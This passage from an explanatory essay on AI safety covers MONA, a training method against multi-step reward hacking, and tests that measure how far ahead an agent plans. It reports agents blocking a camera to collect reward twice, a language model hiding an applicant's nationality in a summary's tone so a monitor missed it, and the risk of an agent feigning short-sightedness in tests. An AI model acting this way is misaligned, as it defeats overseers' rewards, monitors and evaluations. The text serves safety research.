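Shortening the horizon in the objective does not change parts of the system already trained with a longer one. To limit the whole system, engineers would need to know the horizon of every trained part that affects its choices, and would probably have to retrain some of them.

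### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

An objective with a very short horizon can leave an agent useless, as with the robot that never lifts its gripper over the barrier. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way around this in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a method from Google DeepMind. It is meant to prevent multi-step *reward hacking*, in which an agent takes a series of actions to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

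Ordinary training favours the action with the highest $r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\,V(s_{i+1})$, the immediate reward plus the value of what follows. MONA replaces the second term with a judgement by an overseer:

$$\arg\max_a\big[\,r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)\,\big].$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on people's judgements or a hand-written rule. Training runs as follows:

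1. The agent acts through whole episodes, as usual.
2. The training program cuts each episode into single steps.
3. The overseer scores the action at each step for its likely usefulness, without looking at what it led to, and the program adds this score to the immediate reward.
4. The program makes high-scoring actions more likely. It passes no reward from later steps back to earlier ones.

This resembles a planner that looks one step ahead and then relies on a value function, except that the value comes from the overseer's judgment. An ordinary value function can learn from experience that putting a box in front of the stop button leads to more delivered cups. Under MONA, moving the box earns approval only if the overseer thinks it is a good idea.

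Farquhar and colleagues tested this in Camera Dropbox, a simulated 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole. It earns 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 per step, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box enter the hole. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes in and collect the reward twice. For the overseer, the researchers used the value function of a policy that does the task properly.

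*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates of reward hacking and intended behavior. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never hacked the reward and did the task as intended in 99.9% of cases. Heath took these figures from data the original researchers had released, so they are not an independent replication.

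Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, from 1 up to the full 50. Reward hacking became more common as the horizon grew. When they added noise to the overseer's judgements, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. In versions where the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were safe. A designer would like to find a horizon for the robot arm that is long enough for the task but too short for the hack. But the researchers knew what the hack was and how many steps it took, and a designer without that knowledge has to guess a low horizon.

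The effect of a longer horizon isn't always gradual. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example where an agent that optimises one step ahead ends with a total reward of 91, while one that optimises two steps ahead ends with −91. Safe behaviour at one horizon is therefore weak evidence of safe behaviour at a slightly longer one.

How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer. In theory, MONA with a perfect overseer finds the best possible policy. With a real one, the agent won't learn good strategies whose merits the overseer can't see in advance. The standard example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a blunder. In Heath's small trials, the best run with approval from a trained classifier instead of perfect judgements still showed no reward hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low rate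 mainly to too little training. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it is unclear how much of the loss would remain after a full run.

Some of the lost reward would have come from unwanted behaviour. In another of the original experiments, a language model summarised loan applications and then used its summaries to accept or reject them. The researchers had arranged the data so that the applicant's nationality always gave the right answer, while cash flow gave it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4. MONA reached about that level. Ordinary training exceeded it because the model learned to hint at the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, and a monitor failed to notice the hints.

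The loan task also shows how the protection can fail. When the researchers based approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from the summary, hidden use of nationality came back. A jumpy model can predict where a robot's action leads, so an overseer might use it to construct approval. If the overseer simply turned the predicted reward into approval, the agent would again be learning to maximise distant reward. Farquhar and colleagues place simulated outcomes near the unsafe end of their list of ways to construct approval, and say that a perfect simulator running the agent's own policy would create much the same incentives as ordinary training.

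MONA's limit also depends on the unit used. Designers choose what counts as a "step", such as one reply in a conversation, and the method does not prevent hacks that fit within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping the step safely smaller than any in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. If each of the arm's actions is a skill lasting 50 environment steps, the arm could move the box in front of the button before the first MONA step ends.

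The method also removes only the incentive that training would create. An agent might have picked up long-term aims elsewhere, or it might stumble on the start of a hack that happens to earn immediate reward. If someone later adds a planner with its own long-range scoring, that planner would bypass the limit. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, but recommended studying it with much more capable systems in mind.

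### Finding where the choice flips

An agent's settings show how far ahead its designers intended it to plan. To measure how far ahead it actually plans, engineers can adapt the delay test suggested earlier for the stop button, using a harmless choice instead of the dangerous one. They offer the agent 1 unit of reward immediately or 10 units after a delay of 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 or 400 environment steps, and find the longest delay at which it still usually waits. They then replace only the model and repeat the test.

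An agent that discounts by $\gamma$ and can foresee the payoff should wait if $10\gamma^d > 1$, where $d$ is the delay. The longest delay worth waiting for is therefore 21 steps for $\gamma=0.9$ and 229 for $\gamma=0.99$. The table applies this to the three agents from earlier: A, which plans without a value function; B, which has one; and C, which acts from a trained policy. A and B apply their model 10 times. The new model jumps 20 steps at a time and predicts the reward earned along the way. B and C have already practised the choice.

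| Agent | Longest wait, one-step model | Longest wait, jumpy model |
|---|---|---|
| A, discount 0.99 | 10 | 200 |
| A, discount 0.9 | 10 | 21 |
| B, discount 0.99 | 229 | 229 |
| C, discount 0.99 | 229 | No model to replace |

If the flip point moves when only the model changes, as it does for A, the old model helped set the limit. Changing the size of the payoff also helps identify the cause. If the later reward rises from 10 units to 100, an agent limited by a discount of 0.99 should wait up to 458 steps, but one limited by a lookahead of 10 should still wait at most 10.

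B needs a second version of the test, with a payoff that it has never collected but that its model could predict. Otherwise the engineers learn only that its value function reflects the practice trials, and a new model might let B find unfamiliar payoffs much further away.

Psychologists have run tests like this on animals for decades. They commonly add a pause after the reward so that every trial lasts equally long, a precaution that *A general theory of intertemporal decision-making and the perception of time* (2013) describes. Without the pause, an agent could gain by taking the small reward and starting the next trial sooner. *Simple learning models can illuminate biased results from choice titration experiments* (2013) deals with distorted results from procedures that adjust the options in response to the subject's choices. For an artificial agent, it would be sensible to switch off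 learning during the test and present the delays in random order.

The timing of a test can also matter. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes a simulated agent whose effective horizon grew as it ran. It took the instant reward every time at first and began to collect the delayed one only later, so a single test at the start would have missed the change. Another agent in the paper always planned to take one more instant reward before pursuing the delayed one, so it never pursued it. Engineers should therefore record an agent's plans as well as its actions, since this agent never collected the delayed reward even though its planning horizon included it.

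The delayed effect can also be harmful. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) proposes a simulated world with a "salty bean" that brings an immediate benefit but makes the agent thirsty after a fixed delay. To use the bean safely, the agent has to secure a source of water first. An agent that prepares for the thirst has taken the delay into account, whether by planning or from experience.

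These tests measure how far ahead the agent plans only in the situations tested. An arm that ignores a payoff 100 steps away when it involves coloured blocks may still respond to one that involves boxes and buttons, if its value function was trained more on those. Tests in which effects arrive on schedule also reveal little about rare risks, as the paper with the salty bean acknowledges. Payoffs that depend on other people may need their own tests. In a simulated game of trust and repayment, *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015) found that players who planned two exchanges ahead had trouble keeping up a deception because they took their gains too early, while players who planned seven ahead were generally more consistent. A test with blocks wouldn't reveal that difference. None of these tests would be reliable if the agent recognised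 the test and had a reason to appear short-sighted.

So the result is best read as a minimum for the agent's horizon. An agent that waits 200 steps for a reward in the test can act for the sake of something at least 200 steps away, but one that doesn't wait 20 steps may still wait that long in other settings.

### Pressure to raise the limit

The main practical objection to a deliberate limit is that people will want to remove it. Many useful tasks are long, and planners that look too few steps ahead often fail at them. A company that holds its robots to 50 steps may lose customers to one that allows 500, and its own engineers will have a good argument for an exception each time a task needs 60. If companies drop the limit once it loses them customers or blocks useful tasks, it gives little protection against the systems that people worry about most.

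This objection is largely right. A declared limit doesn't remove the pressure, but it gives an auditor something to check. A developer could publish the limit in environment steps and seconds, the horizon of each trained part, and the flip points before and after every change of model. If the limit went from 50 steps to 500, the change would be on record, and somebody would have to justify it. When a better model loosens a limit that came from compounding error, the developer may report only an improvement in accuracy. An audit helps only if the auditor has access to the system and somebody is willing to act on the findings.

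Developers could also relieve some of the pressure by leaving long-range planning to people, as researchers did when they gave the real robot an intermediate picture. A person can divide a long job into short legs, each within the limit. This takes people's time, and they have to check the whole sequence as well as each leg. It also works only while people choose the intermediate goals. If a higher-level jumpy model chooses them instead, the 50-step limit will still hold for every leg, but the agent will be planning as far ahead as the higher-level model can predict.
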